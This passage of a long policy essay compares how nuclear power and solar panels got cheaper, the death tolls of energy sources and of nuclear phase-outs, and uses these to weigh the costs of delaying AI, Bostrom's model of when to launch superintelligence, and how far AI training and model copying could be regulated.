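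*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) breaks down the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012 by factors such as the amount of silicon, the size of the factory and the share of its output that worked. Panels that turned more of the light into electricity accounted for almost 25% of the fall, more than any other factor. Public and private research was the most important cause of all these improvements over the whole period, though after 2001 larger factories mattered nearly as much. Practice on the production line contributed less than either, so "learning curve" is a slightly misleading name for the trend.

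### Why small units get cheaper faster

A gigawatt of capacity takes one large reactor or 2.5 million 400-watt panels. A factory manager who tries a new way of making panels can see within days whether it works, and loses only a few panels if it doesn't. The three reactors that joined the grid in 2025 took between 62 and 163 months to build, and by the time a project like that ends, many of the people who made the early decisions have moved on.

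*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) found that "granular" energy technologies, whose units are small, cheap and easy to replicate, improved faster than "lumpy" ones, whose units are large and expensive. Granular technologies had higher learning rates, and unit size accounted for about a third of the variation. This held even when the researchers removed savings that came from making each unit bigger. Technologies with cheaper units also went from 1% to 50% of their market more quickly, but unit cost accounted for only 22% of that variation. Cars, for example, are fairly small but spread slowly because they needed roads and changed how people lived.

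Wilson and colleagues also looked at cost overruns on 350 electricity projects and found that larger nuclear, hydroelectric and fossil fuel plants tended to be riskier investments than smaller ones, while larger solar and wind farms tended to be safer. A big solar farm is mostly a small one repeated many times, but a big reactor is harder to build than a small one.

These are simple correlations, as the researchers acknowledge, and they leave out other influences such as profitability. Size also doesn't fully explain nuclear power's record. Nuclear power had one of the lowest learning rates in the data, well below zero, as did equipment for removing sulphur from coal smoke. Regulation plays a large part in both, which suggests it may contribute to their low learning rates, though two cases can't prove much. Both technologies still spread where governments strongly backed them.

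*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) compares 12 low-carbon technologies and attributes the differences in how fast their costs fell to how complex the design is and how much builders have to customise it. According to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, engineers can't easily simulate a very complex technology or test it in a laboratory, so improving its design takes a long time. When builders have to customise a technology, lessons from one site may not apply at the next. A solar panel is simple and works in much the same way in Chile and in Germany, while a nuclear plant is complex and its builders have to adapt it to local earthquake risk, cooling water and rules.

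The last item on that list shows why this argument is hard to separate from the one about regulation. If every national regulator asks for its own changes to a design, then regulation is one reason that reactors need customising, and people who blame customisation may be describing the same design changes as people who blame regulators.

Malhotra and Schmidt warn that complex, customised technologies may improve much more slowly worldwide than they have in a few favourable markets. If they are right, other countries can't count on lowering reactor costs as South Korea did just by building more reactors.

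Unit size and learning rates don't fully explain how fast a technology spreads, because somebody also has to pay for the early, expensive units. Concentrated solar plants use fields of mirrors to heat a fluid and drive a turbine, so they are large and fairly complicated. IRENA gives them a learning rate of 37%, higher than that of ordinary solar panels. Yet the world has only 8.4 gigawatts of concentrated solar, and its electricity costs $115 per megawatt-hour. It started out expensive and few people bought it, so its capacity hasn't doubled many times and it has benefited little from its high learning rate.

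### Who paid for cheap solar

Governments paid for ordinary solar panels. Gregory Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) traces the technology through American research, a German market and Chinese factories. The American government bought early cells for satellites and, after the 1973 oil crisis, funded research. Japan subsidised panels on house roofs in the 1990s.

In 2000 Germany passed a law that guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years. The price started at about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what German households were then paying for power. Customers covered the cost through a surcharge on their bills. By 2014 the surcharge for all renewables was more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

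German demand gave Chinese companies a reason to build factories, and Chinese banks and local governments helped with loans and land. When European countries cut their subsidies, China introduced a guaranteed price of its own. It now has more than 90% of the world's capacity for making solar panels.

Kavlak and colleagues think policies like these were central to the fall in costs, because a growing market encouraged companies to do research and build bigger factories. Research funding can also remain useful long after a product goes on sale, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group that summarized work from Trancik's laboratory.

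Government support still affects the cost of solar power. A solar farm buys no fuel, so nearly all of its cost comes at the start, and its owner has to borrow heavily. Lenders charge less if they know what price the electricity will sell for. Dardour and colleagues cite research finding that good long-term contracts can cut the levelized cost by 30–40% through cheaper finance alone, and governments back many of those contracts.

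But public money can't be the whole explanation, because reactors had plenty of it too. For most of the late twentieth century, rich countries spent more on nuclear research than on solar research. The United States has limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents since 1957. Britain gave Hinkley Point C a German-style guarantee of a fixed price for 35 years, yet the plant's estimated cost has kept rising.

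The German subsidy probably worked so well because panels are small. Thousands of households and farmers could respond to it at once, and manufacturers could open a new factory within a year or two and compete to supply them. A guaranteed price for a reactor supports a single project, which may be the only one of its kind in the country.

Germans paid for a lot of expensive electricity, and people elsewhere got much of the benefit. In Pakistan, solar's share of electricity rose from 6.6% to 18.8% in three years, much of it on rooftops or off the grid. Some buyers there wanted panels because they had become cheap. By then solar needed much less help from governments, but it wouldn't have reached that point so soon without their earlier support.

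### Which was faster at its best

Solar is growing much faster than nuclear power now, but supporters of nuclear power say it grew faster during its peak years. Cao, Cohen and colleagues (2016) made this case in *China-U.S. cooperation to advance nuclear power*, published in *Science*. They compared how much low-carbon electricity countries added per person each year, using each country's fastest decade. Sweden and France, which were building reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, added far more than countries that had since built wind and solar.

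French reactors produced about 250 terawatt-hours more in 1990 than in 1980. France had about 55 million people, so nuclear output per person rose by an average of roughly 450 kilowatt-hours each year.

In *Relative deployment rates of renewable and nuclear power*, Lovins, Palazzi and colleagues (2018) replied that the result depended on the choice of measure. Dividing by population makes small countries look better, but a fast programme in Sweden adds little to the world's supply. They preferred to compare total output, which put renewables ahead.

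Worldwide, nuclear output rose by around 1,300 terawatt-hours during the 1980s, its best decade. Solar output rose by about 2,500 between 2015 and 2025, and wind output rose by nearly 2,000 more. Solar also grew more after adjusting for population, adding about 32 kilowatt-hours per person per year in the last decade, compared with about 27 for reactors in the 1980s. Wind added roughly another 25.

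Comparisons of individual countries still partly support Cao and colleagues. Finland gets more wind power per person than any other country, at 4,015 kilowatt-hours in 2025. Even if it had built all of that in ten years, it would have added only about 400 kilowatt-hours per person a year, less than France did with reactors. China added about 340 kilowatt-hours of solar and wind per person in 2025, a record year, but France averaged more than that for a decade. A country that built both wind and solar as fast as it could might add more than France did.

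Measuring output from a peak decade also favours reactors, because it counts from when plants open and leaves out most of the years spent building them. France had been working towards its 1980s boom since the Messmer Plan.

The two sides were asking different questions. France and Sweden show how quickly a determined government could build reactors under good conditions. The world total shows how much people actually built, and few governments had those conditions or wanted to repeat what France did. The world total is more useful for explaining why solar spread so widely, though the French and Swedish examples might matter more to someone choosing a policy for a country with skilled reactor builders.

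### Storage and wires

IRENA's average prices for solar and wind leave out most of the cost of storage, backup and new power lines. Solar panels also become less valuable as more are built, because they all produce at midday. In parts of Europe and Australia, the midday price of electricity now often falls to zero or below.

Batteries have quickly become cheaper, which fits the argument about small units because a large battery is made of thousands of identical cells. A four-hour grid battery cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, nearly 30% less than a year earlier and 95% less than in 2010. About a quarter of the large solar farms that opened in 2025 came with batteries.

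IRENA has also estimated the cost of solar with enough panels and batteries to deliver steady power 95% of the time. At very good sites, it was $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour in 2025, down from more than $100 in 2020. One project in the United Arab Emirates is meant to supply a constant one gigawatt from 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries. Its power would cost around $70 per megawatt-hour, less than EIA's estimate for a new American reactor.

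But few places are as sunny as the Emirates, and 95% reliability still leaves the equivalent of about 18 days a year for something else to cover. Northern countries have a harder problem in winter, when the days are short and the wind can drop for days at a time. Because of these lulls, wind farms with batteries generally cost more than solar farms with batteries, though combining wind and solar lowers the cost. Most technologies that store energy for longer than a normal battery are still expensive.

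Storage is also small so far. Ember estimates that the world installed 250 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025, which could move 14% of that year's additional solar power to other times of day. Those batteries could meet the world's electricity demand for about four minutes.

Grid connections are the other bottleneck. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting to connect, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IEA report describes nuclear growth and need for grid flexibility*. The IEA thinks better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects fairly soon. Reactors need power lines too, but one reactor site needs far fewer new connections than several hundred solar and wind farms.

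The need for more storage and grid capacity has not stopped solar from growing so far. Solar output rose by 30% in 2025, the highest rate in eight years. But solar still made only 8.7% of the world's electricity, and storage and grids will matter more as that share rises. The need for them is the best reason to think that reactors could be worth their higher price in some countries.

### Small modular reactors

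If small factory-made units get cheaper faster, an obvious idea is to make reactors smaller. A small modular reactor usually has a capacity of up to about 300 megawatts, and its designers want factories to make most of it in large pieces that workers assemble on site. Though small for a reactor, a 300-megawatt unit has the capacity of 750,000 solar panels.

Shrinking a reactor also has a cost. Engineers often assume that the cost of a plant grows with its size to the power of about 0.6. A 300-megawatt reactor would then cost 49% as much as a 1,000-megawatt one but produce only 30% as much, so each kilowatt would cost about 62% more. The learning curve shows how many units a company would need to build before that disadvantage was gone, if large reactors stayed at the same price:

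| Learning rate | First small reactor to match a large one per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5th |
| 10% | 24th |
| 5% | about the 670th |

The case for small reactors therefore depends on their learning rate, or how much costs fall as more are built, and by late 2026 nobody had shown what it was. Measuring it would take several power stations of the same design with published costs. The Russian and Chinese plants are closer to prototypes than to mass-produced units. Russia's floating plant has two 35-megawatt reactors and took about twelve years to build. A Chinese plant with two small gas-cooled reactors took nine years from the start of construction to grid connection.

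NuScale, the American company that got its reactor design certified in 2023, lost its first power plant project the same year. The target price of the plant's electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, and too few local utilities signed up to buy it.

Ontario's plan for four 300-megawatt reactors at Darlington will be a better test. The 2025 budget was 20.9 billion Canadian dollars, including 6.1 billion for the first reactor and 1.6 billion for shared facilities. That leaves an average of 4.4 billion for each of the other three, 28% less than for the first. The formula then gives a learning rate of about 19%, close to the long-run rate for solar panels and far better than the American or French record with large reactors.

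The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade group, expects large reactors to provide most of the nuclear capacity added up to 2050, and says that repeating proven designs is the fastest way to expand. Darlington's first small reactor isn't due until around 2030, so nobody will know whether the later ones are cheaper until some years after that.

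## What the slowdown of nuclear power cost

People who regret the slowdown often say that it caused deaths. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says that closing German reactors after Fukushima "killed thousands of people due to more air pollution". That is probably true where coal replaced the reactors. The toll is much smaller where gas replaced them, and zero if the real alternative was solar or wind. Even the highest estimates of these deaths don't settle whether to be cautious about AI, because a very small cut in the risk of human extinction would outweigh them.

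### Deaths per unit of electricity

The usual evidence is the death rates in Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*. They include deaths from accidents and air pollution, but not from climate change.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | Air pollution |
| Oil | 18 | Air pollution |
| Gas | 3 | Air pollution |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | One dam failure in China in 1975 |
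| Wind | 0.04 | Accidents |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | The Fukushima evacuation |
| Solar | 0.02 | Accidents |

A terawatt-hour is about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Powering a town of that size with coal would cause about 25 early deaths a year, while nuclear power would cause about one every 33 years.

Our World in Data calculates nuclear power's death rate by adding 433 deaths from Chernobyl to 2,314 from Fukushima, then dividing by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that reactors produced worldwide from 1965 to 2021. Its article *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* explains both tolls. The Chernobyl explosion killed two workers, and radiation sickness killed 28 more people within weeks. The toll also includes 19 people who survived radiation sickness but died by 2006, many from unrelated causes. The remaining 384 deaths are an estimate of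 deaths from thyroid cancer. Children drank contaminated milk, and a United Nations committee links about 4,800 later cases of the cancer to the radiation. The estimate assumes that 8% of those patients will eventually die of it.

At Fukushima, radiation accounts for one death and the evacuation for the other 2,313. More than 160,000 people left their homes, hospitals and care homes, and many spent months in crowded gyms. AI Impacts doubts that the evacuation deaths belong in the count unless staying would have killed more people. Deaths from this precaution against radiation make up 84% of the nuclear total, and without them the nuclear death rate would be about 0.004.

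Other estimates for Chernobyl are much higher. The World Health Organization suggested 4,000 deaths in 2005, and some researchers have suggested 16,000 to 60,000. These figures rely on the linear no-threshold model. But even 60,000 deaths would raise the nuclear rate to only 0.64, about a fifth of the rate for gas, so the dispute over the linear model has very little effect on this comparison, though it matters a lot for radiation rules.

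The fossil fuel rates are less certain. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) takes them from a 2007 study of European power plants. Plants elsewhere are often dirtier and closer to cities, and in newer research scientists find air pollution more harmful than they used to think. Our World in Data suggests the true world average for coal could be 93 to 224 deaths per terawatt-hour.

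### AI Impacts' sum for the United States

AI Impacts uses these rates to estimate how many American deaths cheaper reactors could prevent. The United States uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and AI Impacts supposes that 20% of this, or 800 terawatt-hours, switches to nuclear power. That would roughly double what American reactors produce now. Replacing coal, at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. Replacing gas, at 3 deaths per terawatt-hour, would prevent about 2,400 a year, and in either case the extra reactors would cause about 24.

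AI Impacts also assumes that nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. For 800 terawatt-hours a year, that would save $16 billion annually. The avoided carbon emissions would be worth about another $30 billion, at $51 per tonne.

The $20 figure is optimistic. AI Impacts starts with a new American reactor at $150 per megawatt-hour and assumes that construction makes up 80% of that, or $120. It then assumes South Korean construction costs, which are a quarter of American ones, bringing the total down to $60. But regulation explains only part of the difference between the two countries. If better rules only halved construction costs, the total would be $90, and replacing coal would cost $8 billion a year instead of saving $16 billion. That works out to $400,000 for each life saved, still far less than the roughly $10 million American agencies are normally willing to pay.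 Replacing gas would cost about $10 million per life.

AI Impacts' coal death rate is also out of date for the United States. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman et al., 2023) estimated that fine particles from coal plants killed an average of about 43,000 older Americans a year from 1999 to 2007, but only about 1,600 in 2020. Coal power output fell by more than half in that time, but deaths per terawatt-hour also fell, from about 22 to about 2, largely because plants installed equipment to clean their smoke. AI Impacts' rate is therefore about right for 2000 and around ten times too high for 2020.

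The table repeats the calculation for different alternatives. It keeps AI Impacts' optimistic price of $60 for nuclear power and takes the wind and solar prices from AI Impacts' cost tables, which date from 2020.

| What 800 terawatt-hours of nuclear power replaces | Deaths avoided per year | Money saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, at AI Impacts' death rate | about 20,000 | $16 billion |
| Coal, at the 2020 American death rate | about 1,600 | $16 billion |
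| Gas | about 2,400 | about zero |
| Onshore wind | about 8 | costs $5–27 billion more |
| Solar farms | about 8 more deaths | costs $14–25 billion more |

The differences of eight deaths are not meaningful because the uncertainty in the rates is much larger, so safety is no reason to choose a reactor over a solar farm, or the reverse. The cost comparison depends partly on storage, which these wind and solar prices leave out.

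In 1985, though, nobody could have built enough solar to generate 800 terawatt-hours. When American utilities cancelled their reactors, the realistic alternatives were coal, gas and using less electricity, and coal was at its deadliest. The American slowdown probably did most of its harm before solar and wind became cheap.

Even now, a grid that burns coal can replace it with both new reactors and new solar farms. Solar is an alternative to a reactor only if building one means not building the other.

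### Measured cases

Germany is the best-studied case because it closed working reactors, so estimates don't depend on guesses about what new ones would have cost. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, examined the closure of about half the country's nuclear capacity in 2011. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's output from demand, fuel prices, renewable output and grid limits. They then compared actual outcomes with the model's predictions for a scenario in which the closed reactors had kept running.

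*Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) reports that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after the researchers allowed for faster investment in renewables. An early version of the study estimated the cost of the closures at $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from 1,100 extra deaths. The published version estimates €3 billion to €8 billion, still mostly from deaths. AI Impacts reports that the closures saved only about $0.2 billion a year in waste and accident risk.

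Other estimates for Germany vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint, finds 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of avoidable emissions. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from a campaign group that supports nuclear power, finds 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes by March 2026. Both work out to about 25 deaths per million tonnes of emissions, so the gap between them comes from how much coal reactors would have replaced rather than how deadly the coal was.

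*German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that Germany's nuclear phase-out probably didn't raise carbon emissions overall, because it sped up investment in renewables, which lowered their cost worldwide. The model of German power plants would miss an effect like that. But Germany had been subsidising solar since 2000, and it could have kept both the subsidies and the reactors, and closed coal plants instead.

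*The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) examines what happened after Japan shut its reactors and imported fossil fuels to replace them. Electricity prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power, by up to 38%. People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. In 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population, the study attributes at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 to the higher prices.

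If the rest of Japan suffered equally, the total would be about 4,600 deaths, twice the official toll of the evacuation. That assumption is very uncertain, because cities and the countryside differ in housing and age. It is also hard to separate the effects of prices from those of the earthquake's disruption to people's lives. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra smoke.

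*Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, by the climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen (2013), gives the largest figure. It estimates that reactors prevented about 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009, or roughly 47,000 a year. Kharecha and Hansen multiplied nuclear output by death rates for the fossil fuels, mostly coal, that they assumed would have replaced it. Those rates come from the same 2007 European study that Our World in Data used, so the estimate isn't independent support for Our World in Data's comparison. The estimate also covers only reactors that were built, so working out the harm from the slowdown requires a further guess about how many more people would have built without it.

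### Accidents, waste and weapons

Two bad accidents in sixty years are too few to estimate the risk reliably, and the next one could be worse. But we can calculate how often a terrible accident would have to happen to cancel the benefit. Suppose each one killed 60,000 people, the highest of the Chernobyl estimates above. In AI Impacts' scenario, the extra American reactors would need to have one every three years to kill as many people as the coal plants they replaced. If they replaced gas, or coal as clean as in 2020, they would need to have one every 25 to 40 years. The world has had one Chernobyl in about 97,000 terawatt-hours of nuclear power, which at 800 terawatt-hours a year would be one every 120 years. The Chernobyl reactor also lacked the containment building that American plants have.

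However, death counts leave out some of the harm. The Fukushima accident forced more than 160,000 people from their homes, at least for a time.

Spent fuel takes up little space but stays dangerous for thousands of years. Some countries store it permanently, some reprocess it, and others leave it at the power plants. The number of people it might harm in the distant future is hard to estimate, but it would have to be very large to match the number harmed by coal smoke.

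The spread of nuclear weapons is a more serious objection. When more countries learn to handle nuclear fuel, more of them could make bombs. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, and a worldwide expansion of nuclear power made such a war 0.02 percentage points more likely each year, the expansion would add 20,000 expected deaths a year, as many as in AI Impacts' coal estimate.

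Nobody knows whether the real increase would be larger or smaller than that. The objection is weak against reactors in the United States, which already has thousands of warheads, but stronger against selling reactors around the world.

### The break-even rule

The same kind of sum shows how someone can regret caution about reactors and still want caution about AI. Suppose that holding back AI cost as many lives as AI Impacts' highest estimate for reactors, 20,000 a year, and went on for 40 years. That is 800,000 people. About 8 billion people are alive, so 800,000 is one in 10,000 of them. If the policy lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.01 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.99%, it would save as many people on average as it cost. The general rule is that caution saves lives on balance if

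(cut in the risk) × 8 billion > (lives lost per year of delay) × (years of delay)

This counts only people alive today. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so they can call American nuclear policy a disaster without contradicting themselves. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can do the same if an AI policy would remove even a hundredth of that risk.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett observes that most effective altruists want looser controls on technologies like nuclear power, yet many now treat AI as an exception. He compares them to Bertrand Russell, a famous pacifist who decided after the Second World War that the West should threaten Moscow with a nuclear strike unless it accepted a world government. Russell later changed his mind. The break-even rule shows that treating AI as an exception can be consistent, but Barnett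 objects that the evidence for the danger is too weak, and the rule can't settle whether he is right.

The calculation also proves less than it seems to, because nobody can measure a change of 0.01 percentage points in the risk of extinction. An opponent of reactors in 1975 could have argued that they made nuclear war slightly more likely and used the same calculation to justify stopping them.

The argument for AI caution fails in three situations. If AI has less than a 0.01% chance of killing everyone, no policy can cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points. If delay doesn't make AI safer, perhaps because the work moves to less careful countries, it causes deaths without reducing the risk. And if AI would bring enormous benefits, delay leads to far more than 20,000 deaths a year.

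Barnett emphasises AI's benefits, including faster cures for disease and ageing. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to more than 75 times as many deaths as 40 years of nuclear caution at AI Impacts' highest rate.

| Cost of caution | Lives lost | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 lives a year for 40 years | 64,000 | 0.0008 percentage points |
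| 20,000 lives a year for 40 years | 800,000 | 0.01 percentage points |
| A tenth of all deaths for one year | 6.2 million | 0.08 percentage points |
| All deaths for one year | 62 million | 0.8 percentage points |
| All deaths for ten years | 620 million | 8 percentage points |

Someone who thinks ten years of research could halve the risk that AI will kill everyone should still accept the bottom row if they put that risk at 20%, but not if they put it at 2%.

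### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom works through the case for large benefits in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will die of heart disease without it. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, but might die while waiting. Bostrom rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

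He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate people would live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The 97% is not a risk that Bostrom recommends taking, because the choice leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

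His next model includes it. Each year of waiting, people keep dying at a rate of 1 in 40, while safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage. It pays to wait until another year of research would save fewer people than die during that year. If p₀ is the risk now, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the speed at which the risk shrinks, the best delay in years is

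t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Some worked examples:

| Risk if launched now | Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | none | 5% |
| 20% | 1% | none | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 20% | 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |
| 80% | 20% | 9.4 years | 10% |
| 80% | 5% | 18 years | 32% |

When safety research is very slow, it can make sense to launch at once, because waiting achieves little. A short delay makes sense if research is very fast, because most of the work is soon done. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace.

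One of the model's simplifications biases it toward delays that are too short. It uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, which corresponds to an average of 40 years left to live. The actual rate is about 0.8%, or 62 million deaths a year, because most people are young and the risk of dying is concentrated late in life. About a third as many people would therefore die during a short delay as the model implies. A death rate of 0.8% raises the best delay in the third row of the table from about three years to about eight.

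Bostrom himself also adjusts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. This lengthens the best delays somewhat. Giving extra weight to the interests of old, sick and poor people shortens the best delays, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favors what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until that point and then pausing before full release, often for months or a few years.

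Nuclear power had no stage like this. A utility spends most of the money for a plant before it has a reactor to test, so a pause just before the plant opens is about the most expensive kind. An AI company that pauses before release also loses income, but it can keep studying the model and using it for safety research.

Bostrom warns that pausing AI development could go wrong in practice. A pause that came too early might leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push AI development into the military. People could end up following fixed rules as a formality, and a brief halt could turn into a permanent ban. For these reasons, he says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

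Critics still read the paper as encouragement to hurry. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls its position abhorrent in present circumstances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses a simpler model, in which humanity could rationally accept a risk of even a few percent. In the same model, people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk, which is worrying if they run AI companies.

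The most important limit is that Bostrom counts only people who already exist. Replying to a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't argue that this view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. His 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* gave future generations equal weight and argued that a delay of ten million years could be justified.

Barnett replies that the 2003 argument depends on several doubtful assumptions, including that twice as many galaxies full of people would be twice as good, and that we would value our distant descendants' civilisation just as much after a million years of delay. He finds the second assumption odd from people who worry about AI with the wrong values, because human values could also change greatly in a million years. He adds that a ban that long might mean nobody ever built advanced AI, which he thinks longtermists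 should also count as a catastrophe.

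## Whether AI spreads like reactors or like solar panels

A delay can only make AI safer if somebody can enforce it, which depends on how companies make AI and how it spreads. A government can easily detect a reactor under construction and can refuse to let it open, but it would have much more trouble keeping solar panels off people's roofs. AI resembles reactors when a company makes a new model and solar panels when people use an existing one.

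Training a leading AI model has a lot in common with building a reactor, because it takes months of computation on chips that cost billions of dollars, which only a few companies can afford. Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who gets the file can copy it, run the model on far less hardware than training took, or adjust it for a new purpose. Copying a model is easier than making a solar panel because it doesn't take a factory.

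| | Large reactor | Solar panel | Training a leading model | Copying or using a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and cost of one unit | 1 gigawatt; over $7 billion before interest | 400 watts; a household can afford it | A site of up to about 1 gigawatt; $40–50 billion | A file; small models run on a laptop |
| Time to build | 6 to 10 years | About 2 years for a whole solar farm | 1 to 2 years for the site, then months of training | Minutes or hours |
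| Speed of redesign | Decades | A year or two | Months | Days |
| Ease of copying | Hard | Fairly easy for an experienced manufacturer | Hard without the chips | Very easy once the weights are out |
| Suppliers | A few, often state-backed | Many, mostly Chinese | One company designs most of the chips | Anyone who has the file |
| Who gains | Customers, and people who breathe cleaner air | Owners, and people who breathe cleaner air | Mainly the developer and its customers | Users |
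| Who bears the harm | Neighbours, or a whole region after a bad accident | Almost nobody | Possibly everyone | Victims of misuse, anywhere |
| Pull of rivalry | Weak | Mostly about trade | Strong | Strong |
| Skills lost in a halt | Many | Few | Some, if the halt is long | Almost none |

### Where training resembles a reactor

AI most resembles nuclear power in its cost. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its chips, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear plant. At that price, a one-gigawatt site would cost more than both Vogtle reactors together.

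But a data centre takes much less time to build. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks the growth of AI, found that builders can finish a gigawatt-scale site in two years or less. One reason is that the site consists mostly of thousands of identical racks of chips, and its owner can start using some of them while workers install the rest. In this respect it is more like a large solar farm. A new rule introduced halfway through construction would do much less damage than a similar rule did at a nuclear plant.

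AI hardware also changes much faster than reactors, most of which still use designs from before 1970. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects another fourfold rise by 2027. If a regulator took seven years to approve a hardware design, the design would be obsolete by the time it was approved.

Few companies supply AI chips. Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make a large majority of advanced chips. Solar manufacturing is concentrated too, but advanced chips would be much harder to replace than solar panels, since a country that lost access to Chinese panels could open its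 own factories within a few years.

The temptation to build is stronger for AI than it was for reactors. The IEA reports that leading data centre companies plan to invest $715 billion in 2026, while the whole American energy sector invested slightly less than $600 billion in 2024. Companies spending that much will fight a halt harder than utilities did in the 1970s, when many were glad to cancel their reactor orders.

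International rivalry has the same effect. Many people fear that another country will dominate the world through AI, a fear no government had about power stations in 1975. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), for example, calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Nuclear weapons are a better guide here than power stations, and their record is mixed. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its extreme secrecy. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this that an AI leader's ideas will leak and rivals will stay close behind. On the other hand, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that only about ten countries have nuclear weapons, many fewer than could have built them.

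Ulrik Horn's step-by-step test suggested that AI would retain its skills through a short halt better than the reactor industry did, though a long halt could scatter research teams. Heninger gives the example of Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor and the silicon solar cell. Its research community scattered after antitrust action broke up its parent company in the 1980s, and he thinks it plausible that some technologies were never invented as a result. Existing AI models, however, would work as well after a thirty-year pause as they did before it.

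### Rules for large sites and rules for files

These resemblances suggest that governments can control training fairly well but copying rather badly. A rule about training has to cover only a handful of companies, which need scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Outsiders can already see much of what these companies do. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images, permits and company statements to work out when sites were built, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors with legal powers could find out more. One researcher in Hatz's review, who studied how countries check one another's nuclear arsenals, thinks that checking on AI could become about as manageable if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods in advance.

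Still, over half of the computing power is outside that tracker, and a rule that covered only the largest sites would miss most of the world's chips. In late 2025, 13 large American data centres had about 15% of all the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

A developer could also split a training run between sites. Epoch AI has described a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Splitting the run this way wouldn't hide it well, because each site would still use about as much power as a large reactor produces.

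A bigger problem is that training a model of a given capability takes less computing each year. The IEA cites research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match today's model in four years with a sixty-fourth of the computing. A law covering every training run above a fixed amount of computing would catch all the dangerous models at first. Later, it would catch only those at the frontier, while models as capable as the original ones fell below the limit. Officials could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring in more companies and smaller sites. Reactors don't pose this problem, because the size of plant needed to generate a gigawatt has not shrunk in the same way.

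Once a developer or a thief publishes a model's weights, a government can't get them back. It can still regulate the businesses that run the model for customers and punish harmful uses. Hospitals and banks would mostly comply, but a criminal with a private copy would not. A dangerous model is therefore easiest to stop before anyone outside the company has it.

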